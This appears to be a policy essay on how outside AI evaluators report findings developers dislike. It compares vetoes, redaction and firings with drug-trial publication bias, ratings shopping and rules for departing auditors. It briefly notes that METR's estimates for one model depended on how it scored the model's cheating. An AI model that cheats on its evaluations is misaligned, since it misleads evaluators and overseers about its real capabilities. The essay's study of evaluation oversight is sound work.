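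Three dismissals at OpenAI put that belief in doubt. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

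The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about what its staff may send to outsiders, even to an evaluator it has invited, and an employee can break one with good intentions. A company can also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly when it dislikes what someone has disclosed. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without seeing the messages and the findings of the investigation.

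Regardless of who is right, other employees will probably say less to METR if they aren't sure which ways of talking to it are acceptable. OpenAI's November protocols cover employee discussions, and clear written permission there would help both evaluators and staff.

### Secrets, access and the case for a veto

Developers have good reason to read a report before publication, because an evaluator may not realise that a detail is sensitive. In 2025, METR itself considered publication review "a reasonable expectation", given how sensitive the material was.

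Evaluators can also expose secrets unintentionally. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. According to METR, attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably worry that a more capable attacker might reach it.

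These worries justify checking a report for secrets but not blocking its conclusions. A developer that can redact a training method doesn't also need the power to suppress the sentence "we think the evidence is inadequate". In rare cases, even the existence of a report might be sensitive, for example when it concerns a secret model or an unfixed flaw. Delaying publication until a fixed date would deal with most of those cases.

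Developers might also refuse access unless they have strong control over the results. This is their most practical argument, since evaluators can't report on what they never saw, but the evidence from Anthropic doesn't fit it well. In October 2026, the company had a veto over a review based only on its risk report. In November, it could only redact, even though METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. The two reviews began under different policies, so they aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that a developer can give deep access without a veto. Anthropic seems to have relied on heavy redaction instead.

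Heavy redaction also has drawbacks. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own view instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. Those scientists can also tell whether the evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator without being noticed. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. On that view, redacting a safety method can slow safety work at other companies, even if redacting a way to train stronger models is sensible.

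Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. The evaluators' case is therefore compatible with redaction, if readers know where the gaps are and how much depends on them. It is much harder to reconcile with a veto or a silent exit, which can hide that an evaluator had anything to report. A developer that thinks an evaluator's conclusion is wrong can publish a reply next to it, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4.

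## How clinical trials and drug regulators publish unwelcome results and dissent

Drug companies paid outsiders to test their products long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured what happens when the company also controls publication. In a typical industry trial, a drug company (the sponsor) pays for a test of its drug, and doctors at hospitals and universities (the investigators) recruit and treat the patients. The sponsor wants permission to sell the drug, and the investigators want to publish in good journals. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the drug can be sold.

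### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Unpublished trials are hard to study because there is usually nothing to read. But a company that wants FDA approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of that drug, including the failures, and FDA staff review each one themselves. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained these reviews for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for matching articles.

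| FDA's view of the trial | Number of trials | Published in line with FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) seemed to show that the drug worked. In FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) showed that the drug worked. The drugs also looked more effective in the articles than in FDA's data. The average effect size, a measure of the gap between drug and placebo, was 32 per cent larger in the articles, and for one drug it was 69 per cent larger.

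The articles on the 11 trials in the fourth column resemble the executive summaries of some system cards. Their authors presented the results in a way that made failed trials look like successes. Companies can also obscure a negative result by pooling it with others. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites a finding that 41 per cent of negative antidepressant trials appeared only in a pooled analysis, while 96 per cent of positive ones had an article of their own.

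Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had withheld the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, said that his journal had tried since 2002 to publish more negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. The bias also appears in trials that drug companies don't fund. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites figures for 238 trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit, showing that 86 per cent of the positive trials were published but only 53 per cent of the negative ones. Removing a company's veto would therefore not be enough to get every negative result published, because someone also has to have a duty to publish it.

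### What sponsors wrote into the protocols

A clinical trial's protocol is the plan its investigators must follow, and the ethics committee that approves the trial keeps a copy. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company trials that two Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a requirement to include the sponsor's views in the article. None of the articles from these trials mentioned the constraints.

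Under some protocols, a sponsor could hold up publication without refusing permission outright. It could demand new analyses if its figures differed from the investigators', say that it could not afford the analyses, or ask everyone to wait for a patent. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. It is also unclear who wrote the articles. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials*, which covers the same 44 trials, found no protocol or article stating that the investigators would write, or had written, the report.

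The contracts had not improved ten years later. Among 44 protocols from 2004, 61 per cent let the sponsor own the data or approve the manuscript, and 32 per cent had other constraints, according to Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006).

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that ethics committees in three other countries, Switzerland, Germany and Canada, had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86 per cent) gave the company a right to reject manuscripts or at least to review them. Kasenda and colleagues combined vetoes with rights only to comment because the wording of many protocols was too ambiguous to separate them.

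Their findings on disclosure are clearer. They could compare 268 protocols with the resulting articles, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles the authors implied that they had been free to publish as they liked, but 18 of the protocols for those articles restricted publication.

Some AI evaluators have been more open about such rights. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, while none of the Danish articles disclosed a comparable right.

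### Registering a trial before it starts

Medicine has tried several remedies, which fix different parts of the problem. The simplest is registration, in which the sponsor or investigators enter the trial in a public database before the first patient joins and state which outcome they will use to judge the drug. Anyone can then notice if the results never appear.

Registration also makes it harder for a company to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck. A company that could choose its main outcome afterwards would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one success to announce, compared with 5 per cent if it had to name the outcome in advance. Medical journals have enforced registration. KFF Health News reported in 2008 that 12 journals had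 agreed to accept only trials registered before they began.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four newer drugs, covering 30 trials. Journal articles accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent). For the older drugs, the new study put the share of negative trials reported accurately at 11 per cent. The articles overstated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's own data, so the journals had overstated a real benefit.

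The 2022 study's list of trials suggests that registration helps get results published, but it doesn't stop authors from presenting bad results favourably. All 22 trials with a registry number reached a journal, compared with two of the eight without one. This is a small sample, and the unregistered trials may have differed in other ways, such as being older. Journal articles presented two negative trials more favourably than FDA did, and both trials had registry numbers.

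The remaining gap can be large. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, FDA's files contained two positive trials and five negative ones, but journals published only the two positive trials.

### Making companies post their results

Journals may never publish a negative trial, so lawmakers have also required sponsors to post results in a public database. In the United States, sponsors must generally post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley. The requirement covers both positive and negative results, whether or not the drug ever goes on sale. Sponsors must post at least the basic figures, regardless of what journal editors choose to publish or what publication rights the sponsor holds.

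Many sponsors ignore the duty to post results. In spring 2026, FDA reported that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that FDA did not say which years it had examined. The figure therefore can't show whether compliance is improving.

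FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* suggests that this may be true of a few companies, but that most failures come from poor internal processes. The 70 per cent of results that are in the database would give a fair picture of how well drugs work if sponsors forgot the rest at random, but not if they mostly held back the bad ones. FDA's figure does not show which happened.

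Penalties have been rare. Since 2013, FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices but only eight formal ones, and had fined nobody, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The agency names the recipients of formal notices in its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list. It sent letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs its own tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because FDA does not publicly track compliance.

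Many trial sponsors in the European Union have also failed to publish results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that half of the trials that owed results on the older register had not posted them. A new law took effect in 2022, with a new register, and requires results within 12 months of a trial's end. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports a check by Bruckner's team of the first 234 trials to fall due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98.

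The team found that sponsors had uploaded 47 supposed results files that left out the number of participants, the data for a main outcome, or both. In some files, the sponsor had redacted the data, according to Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Bruckner concluded that nobody at the regulators had looked inside the files.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded quickly. Its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) listed email reminders, better monitoring and regular public figures. Bruckner (2026) reported in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that by November, fewer than 10 per cent of the trials that owed results lacked them. He praised EMA for publishing the share of results that were missing, since a count of results alone would have been a poor measure of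 compliance. But regulators still don't appear to check what is in the results files, so the new figure may count some empty files as reported results.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a rule only required system cards to include a section on external testing, a developer could comply with one sentence that didn't name the tester or give any results.

### Journal rules and checklists

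Journal editors have tried to change the contracts. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells investigators not to accept agreements that restrict their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish them. Editors may refuse an article if the sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish. Investigators can cite this in negotiations, because the sponsor also wants its trial to appear in a leading journal.

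Restrictive contracts have remained common despite the rule. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined 42 Danish trials that ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. In 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, the contract or protocol restricted the investigators' right to publish. Only one of the ten partly sponsored trials had such a restriction. In almost a third of all trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on a draft. None of the trials with restrictions mentioned them in the documents that patients read before agreeing to take part. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they could not share their detailed data.

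One weakness of the rule is that it allows editors to refuse an article but doesn't require them to. Another is that editors usually see the authors' declarations but not the contract. An editor would have had to ask for the protocol to discover the problem in any of the 18 misleading articles that Kasenda and colleagues found.

Reporting checklists set out what the text of a trial report should contain. The best known, CONSORT, includes how many patients dropped out, which outcome was the main one, and who funded the trial. Checklists make gaps easier to spot, so a reader who finds no statement about the sponsor's role can ask why. But an author can complete every item and still misdescribe the contract with the sponsor. Checklists help honest authors who would otherwise forget something, but they do much less to stop a company that wants to hide a result.

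### How regulators publish their own disagreements

A regulator's experts often disagree about a drug, and both the European and American systems publish some of that disagreement.

In Europe, a committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an opinion on each new medicine, and the European Commission then makes the formal decision. Under EU law, the committee must try to reach a consensus. If it can't, the majority's position prevails, but the opinion must also set out any divergent positions and the grounds for them. EMA publishes these with its assessment of the drug, so readers can see how many members disagreed and why.

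AI evaluators have no custom of recording divergent positions. METR mentioned in its November assessment of Anthropic that its team was not unanimous, but the minority had no fixed place to explain its view.

The FDA's medical reviewers and statisticians write separate assessments, which the agency publishes after it approves a drug. On difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public, vote on questions the FDA sets, and explain their votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

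The FDA's public file has gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues asked the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The documents did not include the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. They found the figures for four of these trials on a company's website.

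For a long time, the public also saw little about drugs that FDA turned down. The agency explains a refusal in a "complete response letter" to the company, and the company decided what to tell investors. In 2015, Lurie and colleagues at FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases matched only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the companies mentioned it. FDA has since begun to release the letters, including some for drugs it later approved, such as the Alzheimer's treatment Kisunla, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The press releases are the closest parallel in medicine to a developer's one-sentence summary of an evaluator's report, and FDA's remedy was to publish the letters themselves.

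### Aducanumab

Readers can learn a lot from a drug's file when it includes dissent, as the file on aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) shows. Biogen developed the drug to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It ran two large trials of the same design, with about 3,300 patients in total, and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail.

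Later data from the two trials conflicted. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group. Biogen argued that the second trial had failed because too few of its patients received enough of the drug, and it applied for approval.

In November 2020, the FDA published a briefing document for its advisory committee. The FDA's clinical staff found the successful trial persuasive and largely accepted Biogen's explanation of the other. But in a separate review attached to the document, the agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, argued that the trials contradicted each other and that the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug worked. The committee sided with Massie. When asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful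 trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, given the other evidence, ten of the 11 voting members voted no and one was uncertain.

Massie and the clinical staff reviewed the same results and agreed on what each trial had measured, but they disagreed about whether one successful trial could outweigh one failed trial. A patient's doctor could follow the dispute without redoing the statistics, because the file contained both arguments in full.

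FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market if it changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The marker here was amyloid, which aducanumab clearly reduced. The committee had never voted on whether a fall in amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Anyone who compared the committee's questions with the approval could see that the grounds had changed, but someone who knew only that the experts had voted no and FDA had said yes would have missed it.

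Two weeks later, FDA released its internal reviews and memos. They showed that the head of its biostatistics office had also opposed approval of any kind, and they explained why the senior officials had decided otherwise. By then it was too late to respond to the internal dissent before the decision. The November document had another fault, because FDA and Biogen had written it jointly. The advisers were supposed to judge the company's case independently, but the regulator had helped to write the text that presented it to them. In 2022, the staff of two congressional committees criticised how closely the agency and the company had worked together, including on that document.

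Dissent in the file did not stop the approval of aducanumab, but three members of the advisory committee resigned, and the Cleveland Clinic and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York declined to give patients the drug. EMA's committee recommended against approval in December 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it and end the follow-up trial meant to confirm its benefit.

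Insurers and hospitals could weigh the case against aducanumab from the start because the regulator published the dissenters' reasons even though it overruled them. Biogen's decision to drop the drug doesn't prove that Massie was right. The company said it had not done so over doubts about safety or effectiveness, and nobody can settle the question without the follow-up trial.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

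A drug company and its regulator usually agree on a trial's endpoints before the trial begins. Biogen and the FDA could argue for months about aducanumab, but both used the same 18-point scale. AI evaluators often have no such scale, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. If an evaluator registered its scoring method in advance, nobody could choose the most convenient number later, but registration would not show that the method measures what matters. A strong new model can also make a test useless within months.

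The larger difference is that the FDA sees all the trials a company must submit. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA's files gave them a complete list to compare with the journals. Nobody could repeat their study for AI, because no public body holds a complete list of the tests a developer and its evaluators have run on a model. Researchers can compare a system card with METR's published reports, as they can for the Mythos cards, but they cannot find an evaluation the developer never disclosed. A public register that listed each outside evaluation before it started would supply part of that list, but it would omit the tests a company runs on its own.

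The FDA can also keep a drug off the market until it gets the data it wants. Companies submit their failed trials because they need its approval. An AI evaluator has to ask the company for information. An evaluator embedded in the company may get a great deal of it, but the company can still refuse.

A pill tested in a trial also has the same ingredients as the one a pharmacy sells three years later, but an AI developer can change a model between the test and the release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's warning. AI development moves faster too. METR tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had published summaries for two successors by 9 November. If AI evaluators had a year to post their results, as drug companies do, most readers would learn about a model only after its developer had replaced it.

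## How credit ratings and company audits disclose disagreement

Credit rating agencies and auditors judge the companies that pay them. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and an auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. A company can choose the agency or auditor with the most favorable opinion, and it can stop using one that objects. Regulators have written rules about both problems, which also arise in AI evaluation.

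### Shopping for a rating

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Now the issuer (the company or government that sells the bond) usually pays, and anyone can read the rating. This issuer-pays model gives small investors information they would never have bought, but it also lets an issuer ask several agencies what rating they would probably give and hire only the most generous, a practice called ratings shopping. The *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warn that ratings shopping can inflate ratings and make the agencies' methods less rigorous.

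Shopping for ratings misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, so no agency is too generous on average. An issuer that publishes only the highest rating will still overstate the bond's quality by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

The overstatement grows with the number of agencies, from 0.56 standard deviations for the higher of two ratings to 1.16 for the highest of five. It also grows as the agencies become less accurate. If their errors have a standard deviation of one notch (the step from AA to AA-), the highest of three ratings is on average 0.85 notches too high. For a complicated security where the standard deviation is two notches, it is 1.7 notches too high. Shopping inflates the rating less when the agencies make the same mistakes. If half the variance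 of their errors is common to all three, the overstatement from shopping falls to about 0.60 standard deviations, although the common error remains.

If an issuer approaches three rating agencies and publishes only the most favorable rating, an investor who knows about all three can correct for the selection, but an investor who sees only the one rating can't. The same problem would arise if an AI developer asked three evaluators about a model and quoted only the most reassuring one. AI evaluators have fewer shared methods than rating agencies, so a developer could gain more than an issuer by choosing among them.

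### Single and split ratings

If issuers shop for ratings, securities with one published rating should do worse than those with several, because the missing ratings were probably lower. He, Qian and Strahan (2016) tested this in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* on mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of pools of home loans. Among securities rated below AAA, the top grade, those with one rating lost more than those with several. The returns that investors initially demanded also predicted later losses on the single-rated securities but not on the others, so investors seem to have suspected some of the shopping.

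In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite for a more complicated product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). AAA slices defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. Shopping alone can't explain that, and the researchers concluded that the agencies had catered to issuers by adjusting their own results upwards to match competitors that used more lenient assumptions. An earlier study of 916 CDOs by Griffin and Tang found that those with the largest upward adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

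The evidence of ratings shopping is weaker for ordinary corporate bonds. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) found that issuers seek an additional rating mainly for regulatory reasons, for example when Moody's and S&P disagree about whether a bond is investment grade.

Investors respond to disagreement between rating agencies when they can see it. A bond has a split rating if two agencies publish different grades for it. *Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums* (Livingston and Zhou, 2010) estimates that issuers of split-rated bonds pay about 0.07 percentage points more in yield than issuers of other bonds with similar credit risk, or about $70,000 a year on a $100 million bond. This small cost shows that investors can use a published disagreement without treating it as a scandal.

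Catering is harder to fix than shopping. A regulator can require an issuer to disclose a low rating it didn't use, but such a rule won't reveal a disagreement that an agency dropped before it issued a rating.

### Letting other agencies see the data

One remedy for ratings shopping is to let agencies that the issuer did not hire rate the security. An unsolicited rating of a large company is fairly easy to produce, because the company publishes accounts. But to rate a structured product such as a CDO, the agency needs details of the underlying loans, which the arranger (the bank or company putting the deal together) holds.

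In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended rule 17g-5 to give other registered rating agencies the information that a security's arranger gives the agency it hires, as the SEC later explained. According to the law firm Chapman, the hired agency must list the deals it is rating on a password-protected website and get the arranger to promise to make its data available to the other agencies at the same time. Those agencies can then rate the security without the arranger's permission.

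Unsolicited ratings of structured products have nevertheless remained rare. An agency has to do the analysis without a fee, and it may annoy arrangers who could hire it for the next deal. It must also promise to use the data only for ratings, and if it looks at ten or more securities in a year, it has to rate at least a tenth of them. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* notes that people doubted from the start that the rule would let agencies compete on equal terms.

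METR's reports on the downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models are the closest AI equivalent to unsolicited ratings. For other models, a rule like 17g-5 would give a second evaluator the access that a developer gave the first. The American experience suggests that someone would also have to pay the second evaluator.

### Disclosing the ratings an issuer did not use

In October 2009, the SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* proposed that issuers who use a rating to sell securities should disclose who paid for it, any preliminary ratings from other agencies, and any final ratings they had obtained but not used. The SEC said the purpose was to inform investors when an issuer might have shopped for its rating.

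The draft definition of a preliminary rating covered an agency's view of a proposed structure even if nobody had yet chosen the assets. The Federal Register printed the definition just before the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009). Issuers would have had to disclose a preliminary rating even if they had since changed the security, so they could not have avoided disclosure by making a small change after a poor rating. But investors might have seen a low rating for a design that the issuer had already improved. Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 raised the same difficulty.

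SEC never adopted the proposal. On SEC's list of its 2009 proposals, some entries have a final rule beside them, but this one doesn't.

The EU requires rating agencies, rather than issuers, to disclose every issuer or debt instrument submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer later hires the agency. The UK has kept this duty in its *Rules on the presentation of credit ratings and rating outlooks*.

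Agencies interpreted the EU disclosure duty inconsistently, so ESMA set out when it applies. An agency must list a review if the agency assessed the issuer's creditworthiness and expressed the result in its usual rating symbols, thereby indicating what public rating it would give. The agency lists the name of the issuer or instrument, the type of asset and the date of the review, and keeps the entry for five years.

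But the standard entry does not include the rating. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation suggested adding it, but ESMA left the template unchanged. An investor can therefore learn that a second agency looked at a bond, but not whether that agency gave it a lower rating. The issuer may have preferred the first agency because it was cheaper or faster.

The entry can also come too late. An agency may withhold it for confidentiality reasons until another agency has published a rating. In ESMA's example, one agency gives its initial review on 15 March and another publishes a rating on 25 May, so the first agency's entry need not appear until the first Wednesday in July. One respondent pointed out that investors might already have bought the bond by then.

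There are other ways around the rule. An analyst who tells an issuer "you wouldn't like our answer" has used no rating symbols, so the agency has nothing to list. The EU regulation also exempts private ratings that an agency gives only to the person who ordered them (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2024). Agencies still publish their lists, such as Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2026). But ESMA's cost-benefit analysis does not estimate how much ratings shopping the lists prevent, and the lists place no duty on issuers who shop for ratings.

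Under EU rules, a credit rating agency must tell the issuer its rating and the main reasons for it at least one full working day before publication, so that the issuer can point out factual errors. The issuer has no right to change or block the rating. METR and Anthropic informally agreed on a similar factual check in 2025, but the EU check is required by law and allows much less time for argument.

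### What an auditor's opinion can express

Auditors have more ways to disagree than rating agencies, which can only give a lower grade. Auditors choose among four opinions, depending on whether they found errors or lacked evidence, and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Nearest kind of disagreement over an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | No material disagreement |
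| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated error, or a stated item that the auditor could not check | A limited disagreement over measurement, evidence or a threshold |
| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are not fair | A disagreement over measurement or a threshold that overturns the bottom-line conclusion |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | No conclusion |

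Disagreements over thresholds have a loose but useful parallel in audits. An accounting standard may allow a company to call an asset "cash" only if it meets certain conditions, and the auditor can accept the amount but dispute that the asset meets those conditions. Audit opinions have no parallel for disagreements over the decision, because auditors check only whether a company accounted properly for buying a rival or building a factory, not whether it should have done so.

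The disclaimer is the most useful of the four audit opinions for AI, because it gives auditors a standard term and a fixed place for reporting that they cannot reach a conclusion. An auditor who lacks evidence can't stay silent and let readers assume it approved.

METR's verdict on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report doesn't fit any of the four opinions well, because METR agreed with the conclusion only on the strength of evidence from elsewhere. US auditors handle this kind of case by giving larger listed companies two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate. After a lot of extra checking, an auditor can find that the accounts are fair even though the controls are inadequate. METR's verdict would correspond to a favorable opinion on the accounts and an unfavorable one on the controls.

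Investors in US-listed companies seldom see a qualified or adverse opinion, because the SEC generally won't accept one in an annual report. A company whose auditor objects has to correct its accounts, persuade the auditor or hire a new one. Staff on both sides usually spend days or weeks on more checks and discussion, which resolves most disputes. The SEC's policy gives auditors a lot of influence over the accounts, but the public rarely hears about a dispute unless the auditor leaves.

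### When an auditor leaves

A company could otherwise dismiss an auditor who objected and tell investors nothing about the reason. US rules make that difficult in five steps:

1. The company must announce the auditor's resignation, dismissal or refusal to continue on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days. It can't wait for its annual report, as Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* emphasises.
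2. It states who ended the relationship and whether the auditor's recent reports contained anything other than an unqualified opinion. An older version of the rule for small companies, SEC's *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure*, also covered the two previous years.
3. It describes any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned it in its report if the company had not satisfied it. The company must include disagreements that the two sides later settled. It must also describe certain "reportable events", such as a warning that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it.
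4. The company shows this account to the departing auditor and asks for a letter to SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must publish the letter. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, according to SEC's *Item 4.01 Changes in Registrant’s Certifying Accountant* (2008).
5. If the auditor stays to finish its work, the company files again when the auditor actually leaves. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains that the second filing must cover any disagreements up to that date.

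The company speaks first, but it knows that the auditor will see its account and can contradict it in public.

### Ebix and the $30 million

The accounting firm RSM resigned as auditor of Ebix, a US software company, on 15 February 2021, before finishing its audit of the 2020 financial statements. Ebix filed its account of the resignation four days later, and RSM's letter followed on 22 February.

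One dispute concerned $30 million that Ebix moved into its outside lawyers' trust account on the last day of 2020, in preparation for an acquisition. Ebix counted the money as cash on its year-end balance sheet, although the account also held other people's money and Ebix did not directly control it. Ebix's *Changes in Registrant’s Certifying Accountant* (2021) acknowledged that RSM, the auditor, objected, but called the matter "an initial difference of opinion based on incomplete facts or preliminary information". The SEC's definition of a disagreement excludes such initial differences if further facts later satisfy the auditor.

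RSM (2021) rejected this description. It wrote that it had "repeatedly told the Company" that the money could not count as cash, and that Ebix had not accepted this by the time RSM resigned. RSM also said it had not agreed to two smaller points in Ebix's account: that RSM would accept the money as "other current assets", and that nobody disputed Ebix's ownership of it.

The other problem was more serious. RSM resigned because, despite repeated requests, it could not get enough evidence to understand the business purpose of unusual transactions in Ebix's gift card business in India. It didn't accuse Ebix of fraud or say the figures were wrong. Ebix reported RSM's reason fairly fully in its filing, probably in part because it knew RSM would reply. But Ebix wrote that RSM "asserts" it had warned the chairman of the audit committee that the missing information might affect the reliability of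 the accounts. RSM objected to the word "asserts" because it could make readers doubt what RSM had told the chairman, and repeated the warning in full.

An investor could therefore learn within a week that the two sides had a threshold dispute over the $30 million and that the auditor had reached no conclusion on the gift cards. The investor could also see exactly which sentences RSM disputed, though not who was right about everything.

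The letter left an important gap because it did not comment on a press release about Ebix's "strong business outlook", which Ebix had issued on the day of its filing. RSM noted that Ebix had not asked it to comment on the release. In another release on the day of RSM's letter, Ebix (2021) told investors that its finances were "in better shape than ever" and that the $30 million was back in its operating account. That may have been true in February, but it did not settle how Ebix should have classified the money on 31 December. METR's approval of its summaries in Anthropic's system cards leaves a similar gap, because that approval need not cover the executive summary.

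### What other departing auditors wrote

A departing auditor can also correct what a company says about the scope of its work. The online retailer Overstock dismissed Grant Thornton in November 2009 and gave its own account of their dispute. Grant Thornton (2009) replied that it had never audited Overstock's accounts. It had been reviewing one quarter's figures, which takes much less work than an audit, and had not finished.

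The letter also disputed Overstock's explanation of why Grant Thornton had changed its mind about a refund from a business partner. Overstock attributed the change to further consultation within Grant Thornton. Grant Thornton wrote that it had also talked to Overstock and the previous auditor and received more documents before concluding that Overstock's accounting was wrong.

Outside reports of a dispute can be wrong too. Accounting Today's *Overstock CEO Escalates Battle with Grant Thornton* reported that Grant Thornton had advised Overstock to restate its 2008 accounts to record an extra $785,000 in assets. Grant Thornton wrote in its letter that it took no position on the 2008 accounts. It had advised that investors should stop relying on the figures for the first two quarters of 2009. Overstock's chief executive, Patrick Byrne, responded with a public letter accusing the firm of inaccurate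 statements, but Overstock later restated its accounts, according to Going Concern's *Winners and Losers in the Overstock Restatement*.

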